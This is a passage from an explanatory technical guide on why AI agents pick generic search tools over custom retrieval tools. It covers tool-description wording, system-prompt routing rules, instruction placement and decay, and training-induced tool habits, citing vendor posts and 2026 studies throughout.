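Parameters seem to affect how well a model uses a tool more than whether it chooses that tool. In the scrambling experiment described above, altering only the parameter descriptions changed the fewest choices. Lee and colleagues also tested renaming only the parameters, on 105 requests with 568 tools. The share of correct tool choices rose from 56.2% to 58.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and fell from 58.1% to 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of two requests in each case. Renaming both tools and parameters, however, brought Llama-3.1-8B to 68.6%, compared with 62.9% for renaming only the tools.

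A confusing parameter can still make a good tool return poor results. Hasan and colleagues describe a tool for historical share prices whose description offers a choice between a `period` and a start and end, but doesn't name the start and end parameters or give a date format. In their scenario, a user asks about last March and the agent requests several years of prices, because `period` is the only option described well enough to use. Naming `start_date` and `end_date` in the description and giving the format `yyyy-mm-dd` solves the problem. In the company assistant, a badly phrased query could return the wrong policies, and the agent might then search the web instead.

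Anthropic's format also has an optional field, `input_examples`, for sample inputs. Anthropic suggests it mainly for tools with complicated inputs and estimates that a simple example adds 20 to 50 tokens to the prompt. The field doesn't work for tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as its web search.

The evidence for including examples in tool descriptions is weak. When Hasan and colleagues removed them from the rewritten descriptions, success rates didn't change significantly in any of the five combinations of model and subject area. Some combinations had few tasks, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit. For a tool like `policy_search`, which takes a single string, one short example in the parameter's description should be enough.

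### How long a description should be

Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". It recommends at least three or four sentences covering what the tool does, when to use it and when not to, what each parameter means, and what the tool doesn't return. It gives "Gets the stock price for a ticker." as an example of a poor description. The better version adds which stock exchanges the tool covers, that the price is the latest trade in US dollars, that the tool is for questions about a current price, and that it provides nothing else about the company.

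Other advice favors short descriptions. Conciseness is one of Wang and colleagues' four standards, and they report that OpenAI and Microsoft also recommend it. They flagged 2,904 tools for irrelevant detail, which uses up tokens and may distract the model.

Rewriting descriptions has had mixed results. In tests by Lee and colleagues, EasyTool, which rewrites descriptions as concise instructions, helped some Qwen models, but Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at choosing between similar tools fell from 55.0% to 45.3%. A shorter description did better than a longer one in the finance test described above, but worse in the navigation test. In *BiasBusters*, description length had almost no correlation with a tool's popularity.

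The content of the extra sentences probably matters more than their number. A sentence that helps the model tell `policy_search` from `web_search` is worth including, unlike one about the history of the HR database. Adding a hundred words to each description makes little difference when an agent has two tools, but the words add up when it has hundreds.

### A better definition of `policy_search`

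The company assistant's original definition had the description "Searches HR policies." and one parameter, described as "What to look for". A better version might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "policy_search",
  "description": "Searches this company's HR policies, including parental and sick leave, holidays, working hours and expenses. Use it for any question about what an employee is entitled to or must do at work, even if the question does not mention the company, because the company's rules can differ from national law. Do not use it for news, for general questions about the law, or for other companies. Returns up to five passages, each with the policy's title and the date it took effect. It does not return an employee's own records, such as remaining leave days.",
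  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The topic in a few words, e.g. 'parental leave entitlement'. If nothing relevant comes back, try a related term, e.g. 'family leave'."
      }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The first sentence now makes clear whose policies these are and lists topics in words that employees use. It includes "parental leave" because a close match between the request and the description was the best predictor of which tool a model chose.

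The second sentence addresses the bypass by covering questions that don't mention the company. It also gives a reason, which the model can apply to unlisted topics such as notice periods.

Without the third sentence, the model might search the company's policies for anything that mentions leave. But if an employee asks "What is the legal minimum for parental leave?", the right tool is `web_search`.

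The last two sentences describe the results. The dates help the model identify outdated policies. The note about personal records should keep it from repeatedly searching the policies for how many days off someone has left.

The tool name `policy_search` and the parameter name `query` stay the same because both are clear. The parameter's description now includes an example, so a separate `input_examples` field is unnecessary. The description also suggests a second search term, which makes the agent less likely to stop searching after one empty result.

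A tool's description has to match what the tool does. If the search returns whole documents or leaves out expenses, the description should say so. Wang and colleagues found 3,449 cases in which a description misstated what a parameter means, and a model can't detect such an error before calling the tool.

If an outside supplier provides `policy_search` through MCP, the developer can still improve its description. Hasan and colleagues built a component that replaces the description before the model reads it, without changing the supplier's server. The developer would have to check the replacement whenever the supplier updates the tool.

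## What system-prompt instructions change

Because `web_search` is a built-in tool, the developer of the company assistant can't add an instruction to its description saying not to use it for questions about staff entitlements. The developer can put that instruction in the system prompt instead, along with any others that concern both tools.

### What belongs in the system prompt

OpenAI's 2025 guide to function calling with its o3 and o4-mini models recommends using a tool's description to explain what the tool does, when to call it and how to fill in its arguments. It recommends using the developer's instructions to explain which tool to prefer when several could do the job, what order to use them in, and what to do if one fails.

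In the guide's example, an assistant can calculate a delivery charge by writing Python, which handles any arithmetic, or by calling `calculate_shipping_cost`, a custom tool with access to live rates. The sample instructions give the custom tool priority whenever both would work, and allow Python "only if the custom tool is unavailable or fails". The parental-leave question is similar because the generic tool can return a plausible figure that is wrong for this case.

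A system prompt can also include instructions for when no tool helps. If the policies don't cover a subject, the developer may want the assistant to say so and send the employee to HR. That instruction doesn't fit naturally in either tool's description.

### Three versions of a routing rule

A vague rule for the company assistant might look like this:

```text
Use your tools to give staff accurate and helpful answers.
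```

The model can follow this rule by searching the web, finding the statutory minimum and reporting 70 days. The rule encourages tool use in general, and the steering experiments described earlier suggest that this can increase the number of calls without directing them to the right tool.

An absolute rule names the tool and allows no exceptions:

```text
CRITICAL: You MUST call policy_search before answering ANY question.
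NEVER use web_search for questions about employment.
```

This rule would probably fix the parental-leave question, but it would create other errors. The assistant would search the HR policies when someone asks about tomorrow's weather. An employee who asks for the legal minimum would get no proper answer, because the rule forbids the only tool that can find it. If the policy server goes down, the rule leaves the assistant with no permitted next step, so the assistant might answer from memory or ignore the rule.

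A conditional rule describes the kind of question and what should happen when a search fails:

```text
For questions about what an employee is entitled to or must do at work,
call policy_search first, even if the question does not mention the company.
If nothing relevant comes back, search once more with a related term.
If that fails too, say that you could not find the policy and suggest asking HR.
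Never present a figure from the web or from memory as company policy.
Use web_search for the law, news and other companies. If a question compares
company policy with the law, use both tools.
```

The main risk here is a case the developer didn't foresee. Suppose an employee asks about time off for jury service, and the company has no policy because the law settles the matter. The rule sends the employee to HR when a web search would have found the answer. Narrow wording is also risky with some models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, that model reads prompts literally, especially at lower effort settings, and doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another on its own. A rule that mentioned only leave might therefore not affect questions about expenses.

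OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends conditional rules for judgment calls, such as when to search, and reserves words like "always" and "never" for requirements that hold every time. The conditional rule above contains one "never", because passing off a web figure as company policy is always wrong. The guide also suggests a retrieval budget, which is a rule for when to stop searching. In its example, the model starts with one broad search and searches again only for specific reasons, such as a missing date or a result that doesn't answer the main question.

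### Documentation that agents left unused

The closest measurements of what such instructions achieve come from coding agents. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026) tested agents on coding tasks that depended on new features in version 16 of Next.js, the company's web framework. The features were too recent to be in the models' training data, so an agent that relied on memory was likely to write outdated code.

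The engineers first offered the documentation as a skill, a package of instructions and documents that an agent can load when it decides it needs them. As with `policy_search`, the source was available, but the model had to recognize when to use it. In 56% of cases the agent never loaded the skill.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| The skill | 53% |
| The skill and an instruction to use it | 79% |
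| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

AGENTS.md is a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read at the start of a session. Adding an instruction to this file to explore the project and then load the skill raised the share of runs that used the skill to over 95%. The best setup replaced the skill with a compressed index of the documentation in AGENTS.md and an instruction to prefer retrieval over what the agent remembered from training. The agent still had to open the files it needed, but it could see from the start which files existed.

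The company assistant's system prompt could likewise list the titles of the HR policies. A title such as "Family leave" can prompt the model to search the policies, and it can also supply the search terms.

Vercel found that small changes in the instruction's wording made a large difference. Agents told "You MUST invoke the skill" read the documentation too early, before exploring the project. They relied heavily on the documentation's patterns and missed things about the project. In a test of one caching feature, they wrote the page correctly but left out a required change to a configuration file. Agents told to explore the project first made both changes.

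These results come from a small test of one framework. The pass rates in the table all match whole numbers of tasks out of 19, and if that was the size of the suite, the difference between 79% and 100% is four tasks. The engineers rebuilt the suite during testing because the early prompts were ambiguous, and it isn't clear whether the 56% figure and the comparison of wordings come from before or after. The index and the line about retrieval were added together, so either could have produced much of the gain. Vercel has a commercial interest in agents that write good Next.js code, and the post promotes a command that installs the index, but its engineers had expected the skill to do better.

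Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* shows what can happen when an agent does use the source it is given. Wix, which makes website-building software, had agents build extensions with its command-line tools and write scripts for its APIs. Each agent had the ordinary documentation, a corrected version of it, or a set of curated skills.

On the command-line tasks, correcting the documentation raised completion from 67% to 87%. In the comparison with skills, agents completed 85% of tasks with the corrected documentation and 78% with skills. On the scripting tasks, both reached 80%. Accurate skills cut token use by 30% to 50% on some tasks, but small mistakes erased that advantage. One skill included instructions to build a widget with a React-based library in a project set up for Wix's own system. The agent built that version, found it didn't fit, and started again, using 94% more tokens than an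 agent with the corrected documentation.

Wix also found that agents followed the skills closely and were less likely to look for a simpler solution. A strong routing rule could have the same effect. If the company's search index contains last year's leave policy, an instruction to trust `policy_search` makes the assistant more likely to report last year's figure.

These results don't contradict Vercel's, because Wix's agents weren't choosing between sources. They are also weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests, because Wix asked each agent to judge whether it had completed its task, and the writers corrected the documentation after studying where agents had failed. Those writers maintain the documentation, so they had some interest in it doing well.

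### The order of searches and what to do when one fails

GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*, from July 2026, is about an agent that has only generic search. Copilot code review checks proposed code changes for problems. It originally had its own tools for listing folders, searching and reading code, and these returned extra lines around each match. GitHub replaced them with three shared tools from the Copilot CLI, its command-line assistant: `grep`, `glob` (which finds files by name) and `view` (which reads them).

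In GitHub's benchmarks, the reviews cost more and produced fewer useful comments, although GitHub had expected an improvement. In the traces, agents searched broadly, guessed file paths, read large amounts of code and then found more to search for. The instructions that came with the shared tools suited a general coding assistant, which may need to understand a whole area of the code before changing it. A reviewer can start from the change and look for the few nearby lines needed to confirm or rule out a problem.

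The engineers kept the tools and rewrote the instructions. The new version told the agent to:

1. start from the changed lines and form specific questions;
2. use `glob` and `grep` to narrow down the candidates, running several cheap searches together;
3. open a file with `view` only when it knew which lines it needed.

The agent was also instructed to retry with a simpler search if `grep` failed, and to use `glob` rather than guess at neighboring paths if a path was wrong. In production, the average review then cost about 20% less than in the control group, and GitHub saw no drop in quality serious enough to stop the release. The agent made a similar number of calls, but more of them found relevant code.

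This supports the two lines about failed searches in the conditional rule for `policy_search`. Without them, the model must decide for itself what to do after an empty result, and searching the web is the obvious choice. The evidence is indirect, though, because GitHub measured cost and review quality, and its agent had no custom retrieval tool to bypass.

GitHub tried the same kind of focused instructions in the Copilot CLI and didn't get a similar gain. The CLI handles open-ended requests, often with no specific change to start from, and users may change direction partway through. The company assistant's work is closer to code review, since many of its questions fall into a few recognizable kinds. An agent that does open-ended research might benefit less from a fixed order of searches.

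### A directive that replaced a habit

OpenAI's prompting guide for its Codex models describes a case in which a custom tool replaced a generic one. Codex models often run git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, through a terminal. Some developers would rather have these commands go through a dedicated tool, for instance to log or restrict them. OpenAI created a tool named `git` and added an instruction to the prompt to use only that tool for git commands. This "fully mitigated" the model's use of the terminal for git.

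The published directive tells the model to "strictly avoid" the raw terminal when a dedicated tool exists. It then lists the dedicated tools and allows the terminal only when none of them can do the job. This condition and fallback make it less absolute than the "ANY question" rule above.

OpenAI gives no figures for this case, and it added the tool and the directive together, so the directive's own effect is unknown. Git is also an unusually easy case because git commands are always recognizable and the dedicated tool accepts the same commands as the terminal, so switching loses no functionality. Deciding whether a question concerns company policy takes more judgment, and `policy_search` can't return everything that the web can. Even with a directive, the company assistant will therefore probably still choose the wrong tool sometimes.

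### From capital letters to plain conditions

Developers used to write commands in capital letters because earlier models often failed to call a tool they needed. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than previous models, and that prompts written to prevent under-use may now make these models call tools too often. It recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". For Opus 4.6, it also advises against "If in doubt, use [tool]", because the model is likely to use the tool appropriately without that instruction.

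Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company removed over 80% of the system prompt in its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Some of the removed text repeated the tool descriptions, because earlier models sometimes needed an instruction repeated or gave more weight to instructions near the end of the context. Anthropic now puts instructions on how to use a tool in that tool's description.

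Shortening the prompt also removed contradictions. In transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found requests in which one instruction called for appropriate documentation and another banned comments. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning.

This doesn't show that a routing rule is unnecessary. One example of the change replaced strict rules about code comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code, which the model can read. But the model can't tell from the question "How many days of parental leave do I get?" that this company's rules differ from the law. Coding evaluations also wouldn't show whether an agent had begun to bypass an HR search.

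Under-use hasn't disappeared either. Several of Anthropic's current models have an effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a response. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that at low effort, Fable 5.1 searches less often than Fable 5 did and relies more on what it remembers. Sonnet 5 is also less likely to search when the developer turns its thinking off. A company that runs its assistant at low effort to save money could therefore see more bypasses even if the prompt hasn't changed.

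For Fable 5.1, Anthropic suggests raising the effort for the affected turns or adding an instruction to the system prompt. Its sample instruction covers names from fast-moving fields and includes the warning that "partial background is exactly what makes an out-of-date answer sound authoritative". Questions about parental leave carry a similar risk, because the model has a good deal of background on the law. For the company assistant, the developer could write: "Knowing the legal minimum does not tell you what this company offers, so search the policies anyway."

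So how strongly to word an instruction depends on the model and its settings. Anthropic advises developers to assume that a technique that names a model was measured only on that model, and to test it before using it with another. Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, has its own guide, and Anthropic doesn't mention search in its summary of what is different about the model. A developer who upgrades should rerun the leave question at the effort level the assistant will use.

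### Where to put the rule

An instruction's position in the model's input can change even if the developer doesn't edit it. Developers can put standing instructions in the `instructions` field of the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for agents. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, models from GPT-6.2 onward receive this field after the rest of the input. A routing rule stored there now reaches the model after the employee's question.

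OpenAI recommends this field for guidance that applies only to the current request. It advises developers to put reusable instructions in a developer message at the start of the input, where they qualify for prompt caching, which makes repeated text cheaper to process. A routing rule is reusable, so by this advice it belongs in that message. OpenAI gives no figures on whether GPT-6.2 follows the rule better in one position than the other.

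Experiments on open models show that an instruction's position can matter a lot. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) wrote 1,080 scenarios in which no reply could satisfy all the instructions. In some, the instructions conflicted over which tool to call first. The researchers kept the wording fixed and varied each instruction's position, its label, and whether it came in the system message or a user message. They tested 14 models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, with and without reasoning where possible, and scored almost 1.9 million replies.

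When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the earlier one in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the instructions were in separate messages. If the company assistant's prompt begins with an old line, "Check the web so that your answers are current", and the rule about `policy_search` comes much further down, these models would probably follow the old line more often. Deleting the old line would be safer than emphasizing the new rule.

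The families differed when an instruction in the system message conflicted with a later one from the user, a tool result or a saved note. (For gpt-oss, the researchers used the developer message, which plays the same role.)

| Model family | Replies that followed the earlier system-message instruction |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 63–76% |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, which may explain the difference, although the model families also use different chat formats. Moving the instruction to the end raised compliance by 12 to 20 percentage points for gpt-oss and by 20 to 48 for Qwen 3. GPT-6.2's new placement might therefore strengthen a rule in the `instructions` field, but this is uncertain because the evidence comes from much smaller models.

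When the task was to call a tool or write a file, an instruction placed first in the system message was overridden more often than the same labelled text placed first in a user message. The difference was 6 to 49 points across all models and modes. One possible reason is that all three chat formats also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message. Moving the instruction to a user message therefore also moved it from beside the definitions to after them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the message type from the effect of the instruction's position.

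Laddha and colleagues didn't test what happens when a system prompt conflicts with a tool's description, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Their result for lines within one message might suggest that Claude would follow the description, because Anthropic's template puts the tool definitions before the developer's prompt. But they tested mostly one-line instructions and no Claude models, so this is little more than a guess. A developer can avoid the problem by checking that the two texts agree. They would conflict, for example, if the description of `policy_search` limited it to leave and expenses while the system prompt sent it every question about work.

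The model is also unlikely to report such a conflict. In the tests with two conflicting instructions, at most 3% of the replies that followed one of them mentioned or hinted at the disagreement, so an assistant that ignores the routing rule will usually answer without mentioning the conflict.

### Whether instructions fade in long sessions

A routing rule that works for the first question may work less well after an hour of conversation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), written by agent builders, gives the example of an agent whose system prompt tells it to run tests after every edit. The agent does so for the first few turns and then stops, though the instruction is still in its context. The builders saw such failures consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls.

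In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) measured something similar with formatting rules. In simulated debugging sessions, agents had to follow three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but it obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of sessions at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25.

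The detailed results are more mixed than the title, which suggests that prohibitions in general fade. At turn 25, Mistral still avoided the word "however" in every session and the first person in 97% of them. Of its five prohibitions, only the bans on bullet points and code blocks weakened badly. Gemma 4 31B obeyed almost every rule throughout. The agents also received the rules from a file they read on the second turn, not from a system prompt. Once a model has used bullet points, their presence in its earlier responses may make it more likely to use them again.

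When the company assistant follows the instruction "For questions about entitlements, call `policy_search` first", its calls to `policy_search` stay in the context as examples. Obeying "Do not use `web_search` for entitlements" adds no such examples, which is a modest reason to prefer the first instruction.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) measured how well coding agents followed an instruction as they wrote more code. Each additional function was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following the instruction. At that rate, an agent that began with 90% compliance would fall to about 83% after ten functions. This is an average, and compliance didn't decline steadily. In some runs, the agent failed to follow the instruction early on but followed it again later, which could mean that it never properly picked up the instruction at the start.

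Shortening the history may not help. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents with full histories to agents with compressed ones. Success fell as tasks required more steps, and it fell faster with compression. The experiment measured task success, not obedience to instructions, but it counts against the idea that a long context is the only cause. Compression could be especially harmful if it removed a routing rule or the reason for it.

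Developers can instead repeat an instruction when the agent needs it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* recommends short reminders at the relevant moment over resending the whole system prompt, which would use tokens on rules that don't currently apply. A beta feature in Anthropic's interface lets the harness add such a reminder as a system message after a tool result. The message leaves the model's context once the next user message arrives, so old reminders don't pile up. If `policy_search` returns no results, the harness could add, "Try a related term in `policy_search` before you look anywhere else."

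The strongest models may need fewer reminders. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* explains that the model was built to carry out long tasks largely by itself, and all 12 models in Gamage's experiment are older. A developer can check whether a model needs reminders by asking the parental-leave question at the start of a session and again after 20 or 30 unrelated requests, then comparing which tool the assistant calls.

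## Why agents lean towards familiar search tools

An agent may mostly use grep or web search even when the developer has written a clear description of the custom retrieval tool and a sensible routing rule. The usual explanation is that model makers train their models on many successful runs with particular tools, which makes the models likely to write those tools' names, arguments and outputs. Good evidence supports this explanation, but other causes can produce the same behavior and require different fixes.

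### How training makes a tool familiar

Developers train models to use tools in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce recorded runs, usually successful ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes its outputs in successful attempts more likely. If most of the successful runs search with `grep`, training raises the score of that name whenever the model is about to look for something. In the earlier softmax example, this would give the familiar tool a higher starting score, which the custom tool's description then has to overcome. Training on ordinary text can have a similar effect, as *BiasBusters* found using text that repeatedly mentioned one service.

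Anthropic publishes definitions for tools that run shell commands, edit files, manage memory, and control a desktop or browser. It calls these tools "trained-in" because Claude's training included thousands of successful runs with exactly these definitions. According to Anthropic, Claude therefore calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, and recovers from errors more gracefully. Anthropic's claim is about how well Claude uses a tool, not which of two tools it picks. It is more relevant to a coding agent, which can run grep through the shell, than to the company assistant, because the trained-in tools don't include web search.

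According to OpenAI's prompting guide for its Codex models, the model "was primarily trained using a dedicated terminal tool". It "hasn't necessarily been post-trained to excel at" web search, semantic search (which matches text by meaning instead of exact words) or memory tools, though OpenAI has seen them work. So Codex has a trained habit of searching through the terminal, but the guide gives no reason to expect it to favor web search over `policy_search`.

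OpenAI recommends that a tool replacing a terminal command, like the `git` tool described earlier, resemble that command as closely as possible in its name, arguments and output. A tool that does something new should look different. OpenAI recommends the name `semantic_search` over the ambiguous `search`, and a prompt that explains when, why and how to use the tool, with good and bad examples. It also suggests making the results look different from those of ripgrep, a fast relative of grep, to avoid "the model collapsing into old habits".

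OpenAI gives no measurements for this last suggestion, but it makes sense for a model that predicts text. If semantic search returns a list of file names and matching lines, the model will most likely continue with whatever usually followed such lists in training, which may be another ripgrep command. For the same reason, `policy_search` should probably return passages with a policy title and an effective date, rather than links and snippets that look like web results.

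Google also acknowledges the problem in its *Gemini 3 developer guide*. For developers who find that the model "ignores your custom tools in favor of bash commands", the guide recommends a separate version, `gemini-3.1-pro-preview-customtools`. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, this version is better at prioritizing custom tools such as `search_code`, but its quality may fluctuate on tasks that don't benefit from them. Google doesn't explain how it made this version, so the difference could come from training or from hidden instructions.

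Newer models don't necessarily adapt better to unfamiliar tools. In *Better Models: Worse Tools* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher describes errors that Claude models made when using Pi, a coding harness whose edit tool takes a nested list of replacements. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique`, which made Pi reject the call, while older Claude models did not. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. He guesses that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something similar, where the edit tool has a flatter format and the harness silently repairs malformed calls. These errors affect how a model fills in a call, not which tool it chooses, and a tool with one string parameter, like `policy_search`, leaves little room for them.

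### Experiments on trained habits

The most direct evidence comes from giving new tools to an already-trained agent. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToolAnchor* with Tongyi DeepResearch, a research agent trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed set of tools that included web search and browsing. They added three tools for working with images and ran the agent on 100 questions that required visual search. They compared it with two general-purpose models, one of which, Qwen3-30B, has the same basic design and size as the agent.

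| Average calls per question | Tongyi DeepResearch | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 24.18 | 5.14 | 7.50 |
| Web browsing | 9.62 | 2.72 | 4.42 |
| Image description (new) | 1.84 | 2.37 | 1.88 |
| Object location (new) | 0.37 | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| Cropping and image search (new) | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.69 |

Tongyi made about 8% of its calls to the new tools, compared with 38% for Qwen3 and 26% for Gemini. Much of this gap comes from how often Tongyi searched the web, which its makers had trained it to do. But it also called the new tools fewer times, about three per question compared with five for the other models. The exception was the image description tool, which it called about as often as Gemini did.

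Liu and colleagues call this "behavioral inertia". To test whether the agent could have done better, they took 100 failed runs, had a stronger model replace one decision in each, and let Tongyi continue by itself. Tongyi then succeeded in 23% of the runs when Gemini 2.5 Pro made the replacement and in 17% when GPT-5 did, compared with 11% when it retried from the same point without help. Some of the runs therefore failed because of bad decisions, even though Tongyi was able to complete the task. The stronger models could change any decision, however, so the gain doesn't come only from better tool choice.

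In one of the failed runs, Tongyi used the new image search, dismissed the results as generic, switched to a broad text search and gave a wrong answer. The company assistant would make a similar mistake if it searched the policies, ignored a useful passage and searched the web instead.

The agent's preference for familiar tools was only partial, and more training weakened it. Adding the image tools raised its success rate on a visual-search benchmark from 7.5% to 16.6% with no further training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the larger set of tools raised the rate to 21.6%. First training the agent on the corrected decisions that had led to success raised it to 28.8%.

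Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied why reinforcement learning breaks some habits and strengthens others. They built a text game in which a key usually opens a locked chest, but a few chests have a changed lock that only a hammer opens. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice. They trained small language models from scratch on recorded games, which let them control how often the training data showed a player switching to the hammer at that point, and then applied reinforcement learning.

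Of 10 training runs with small groups of attempts, 9 learned to switch when the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the recorded games. None of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. Reinforcement learning then made the habit worse, because it kept rewarding the key and cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

The results depended on how often the hammer succeeded during training. The model makes $N$ attempts at each problem, and this group of attempts can teach it to use the hammer only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. If a single attempt in group $g$ does so with probability $p_g$, the expected number of successful groups is

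$$E = \sum_{g}\left[1-(1-p_g)^N\right]$$

A training run had an even chance of learning the switch when about 35 of its groups were expected to contain at least one success. If an agent tries a new search tool and succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000, and each group has 16 attempts, it would take about 2,200 groups to get 35 with a success. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had previously been too rare to learn.

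The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold moved with the training method, so the number 35 doesn't apply to commercial models, though the mechanism probably does. If a developer's training tasks rarely reward using a custom retrieval tool, training could make the model less likely to try one. But in runs where the model learned to switch, it usually did so for all nine kinds of obstacle, including those where it had almost never tried the alternative. A developer might therefore be able to train a general habit of using custom tools without including every company's search endpoint in the training tasks.

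A small amount of training can change how often a model uses a tool. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes agents that can operate a program through its screen or by calling MCP tools. Rewarding tool calls regardless of their result raised the rate of tool use on spreadsheet tasks from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 training steps, but accuracy on tasks kept out of training didn't improve. The calls ran without technical errors, but none of the 23 calls to a find-and-replace tool did what the task required. Getting an agent to choose `policy_search` more often therefore helps little if the agent writes poor queries.

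How an agent is trained may affect how it responds when a tool behaves unexpectedly. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 0.86 on a measure of exploration in tests that redirected a tool or a value, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning scored near zero.

### The JetBrains experiment

JetBrains' *We Gave Agents IDE-Native Search Tools. They Got Faster and Cheaper* (May 2026) compared new and familiar search tools in coding agents. JetBrains makes IDEs, which many developers use to write code. An IDE indexes a project's files and symbols (such as function and class names), while grep only matches text.

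The company gave agents access to this index through a single MCP tool that could find files, text, patterns and symbols. A skill with instructions for searching came with it. Each agent did the same coding tasks with and without this package. JetBrains then compared the two results for each task, which prevents differences in difficulty from distorting the comparison. These are the results for Codex 5.2:

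| Measure | Without the package | With the package | Reduction in paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per task | 83.1 s | 79.0 s | 8.3% |
| 95th-percentile time | 268.7 s | 213.2 s | 16.4% |
| Total cost | $44.17 | $41.67 | 5.6% |
| Tasks costing over $0.50 | 6.67% | 4.44% | 33.3% |

(The last column doesn't always match the raw totals because JetBrains calculated it from the differences on individual tasks.)

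All four reductions were statistically significant, and the share of tasks that passed all their tests didn't change significantly. JetBrains had tried four versions of the package and picked the one with the best balance of time and cost, which tends to make the result look better than it is. When it repeated the experiment with GPT 5.4, median time fell by 3.8% on Java projects and 6.9% on Kotlin projects, and cost fell by 4.1% and 13.5%. The improvement therefore persisted, although it was modest for most tasks.

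The models differed much more in how often they used the new tool:

| Model | IDE search | grep | find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Claude Opus | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku | 28% | 33% | 39% |

JetBrains explains the difference by saying that Claude already has strong code search and "leans on what it knows", while Codex lacks it and takes the better tool. The company inferred this from the shares in the table and didn't test it. It didn't report how well each model searches with grep alone, so readers can't check whether the models that ignored the new tool were the better searchers.

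The explanation also fits poorly with two other facts. OpenAI trained Codex mainly with a terminal, which should have given it a strong habit of using grep, yet Codex used the new tool most. JetBrains expects smaller models to benefit more from the tool because they are less able to search without it, but Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models, used it least.

Codex may have followed the skill's instructions more closely. OpenAI says it trained the model to follow instructions in AGENTS.md files closely, and a skill is a similar kind of text. JetBrains could test this by running all three models with the tool but without the skill. If Codex's share then fell towards Claude's, the instructions would explain much of the gap.

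A low share also doesn't mean Claude was wrong to use grep, because some searches are for an exact string and grep handles those well. We can't judge from the share alone whether grep gives better results overall.

### What research agents use

Coding agents have shells, so their use of grep isn't surprising, but research agents often have a wider choice of specialized tools. For *PaperArena*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 784 questions about AI research papers and gave agents tools that included web search, a PDF parser, a figure analyzer, a database of conference papers and a program that runs code. Expert annotators recorded the shortest sequence of tool calls that would answer each question.

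Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as a single agent, called web search more than twice as often as these minimal sequences required, and ran code more than five times as often. Its use of the PDF parser was close to the minimum. The researchers interpret this as a preference for general-purpose tools.

These ratios are weaker evidence of bypass than they may seem. Any retry raises the count above the minimum, and an agent is more likely to retry a program that crashes or a web query that finds nothing than a parser that has already opened the file. A specialized tool's count would have to fall below the minimum to show that the agent used web search in its place, and the PDF parser's count didn't. The agent was inefficient, though. It averaged 9.8 steps per question and answered 36% correctly, while human experts averaged 6.5 steps and answered 83.5% correctly on a subset of 200 questions.

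The nine models in *PaperArena* date from 2024 and 2025. Later measurements suggest that the preference varies from model to model. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) gave models a tool for searching research papers, along with Google search and a web browser. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.1, used Google and the browser heavily, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro relied more on the paper search. Since the models had the same tools, this difference fits the idea that each maker's training produces its own habits. However, for most models, the evaluation filtered out about half to four-fifths of the Google searches because the results gave away the benchmark's answers, and this may have influenced which tools the models used next.

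A more recent study, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026), found that a shell tool received most of the calls on every research task it tested. Research tasks involve running a lot of code, so this doesn't show that the agents neglected better tools. One task came closer to showing that, because some agents fetched similarly named but wrong model repositories even though they had a link to the right one.

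None of these studies covers workplace questions like the one about parental leave.

### Other explanations for the same behavior

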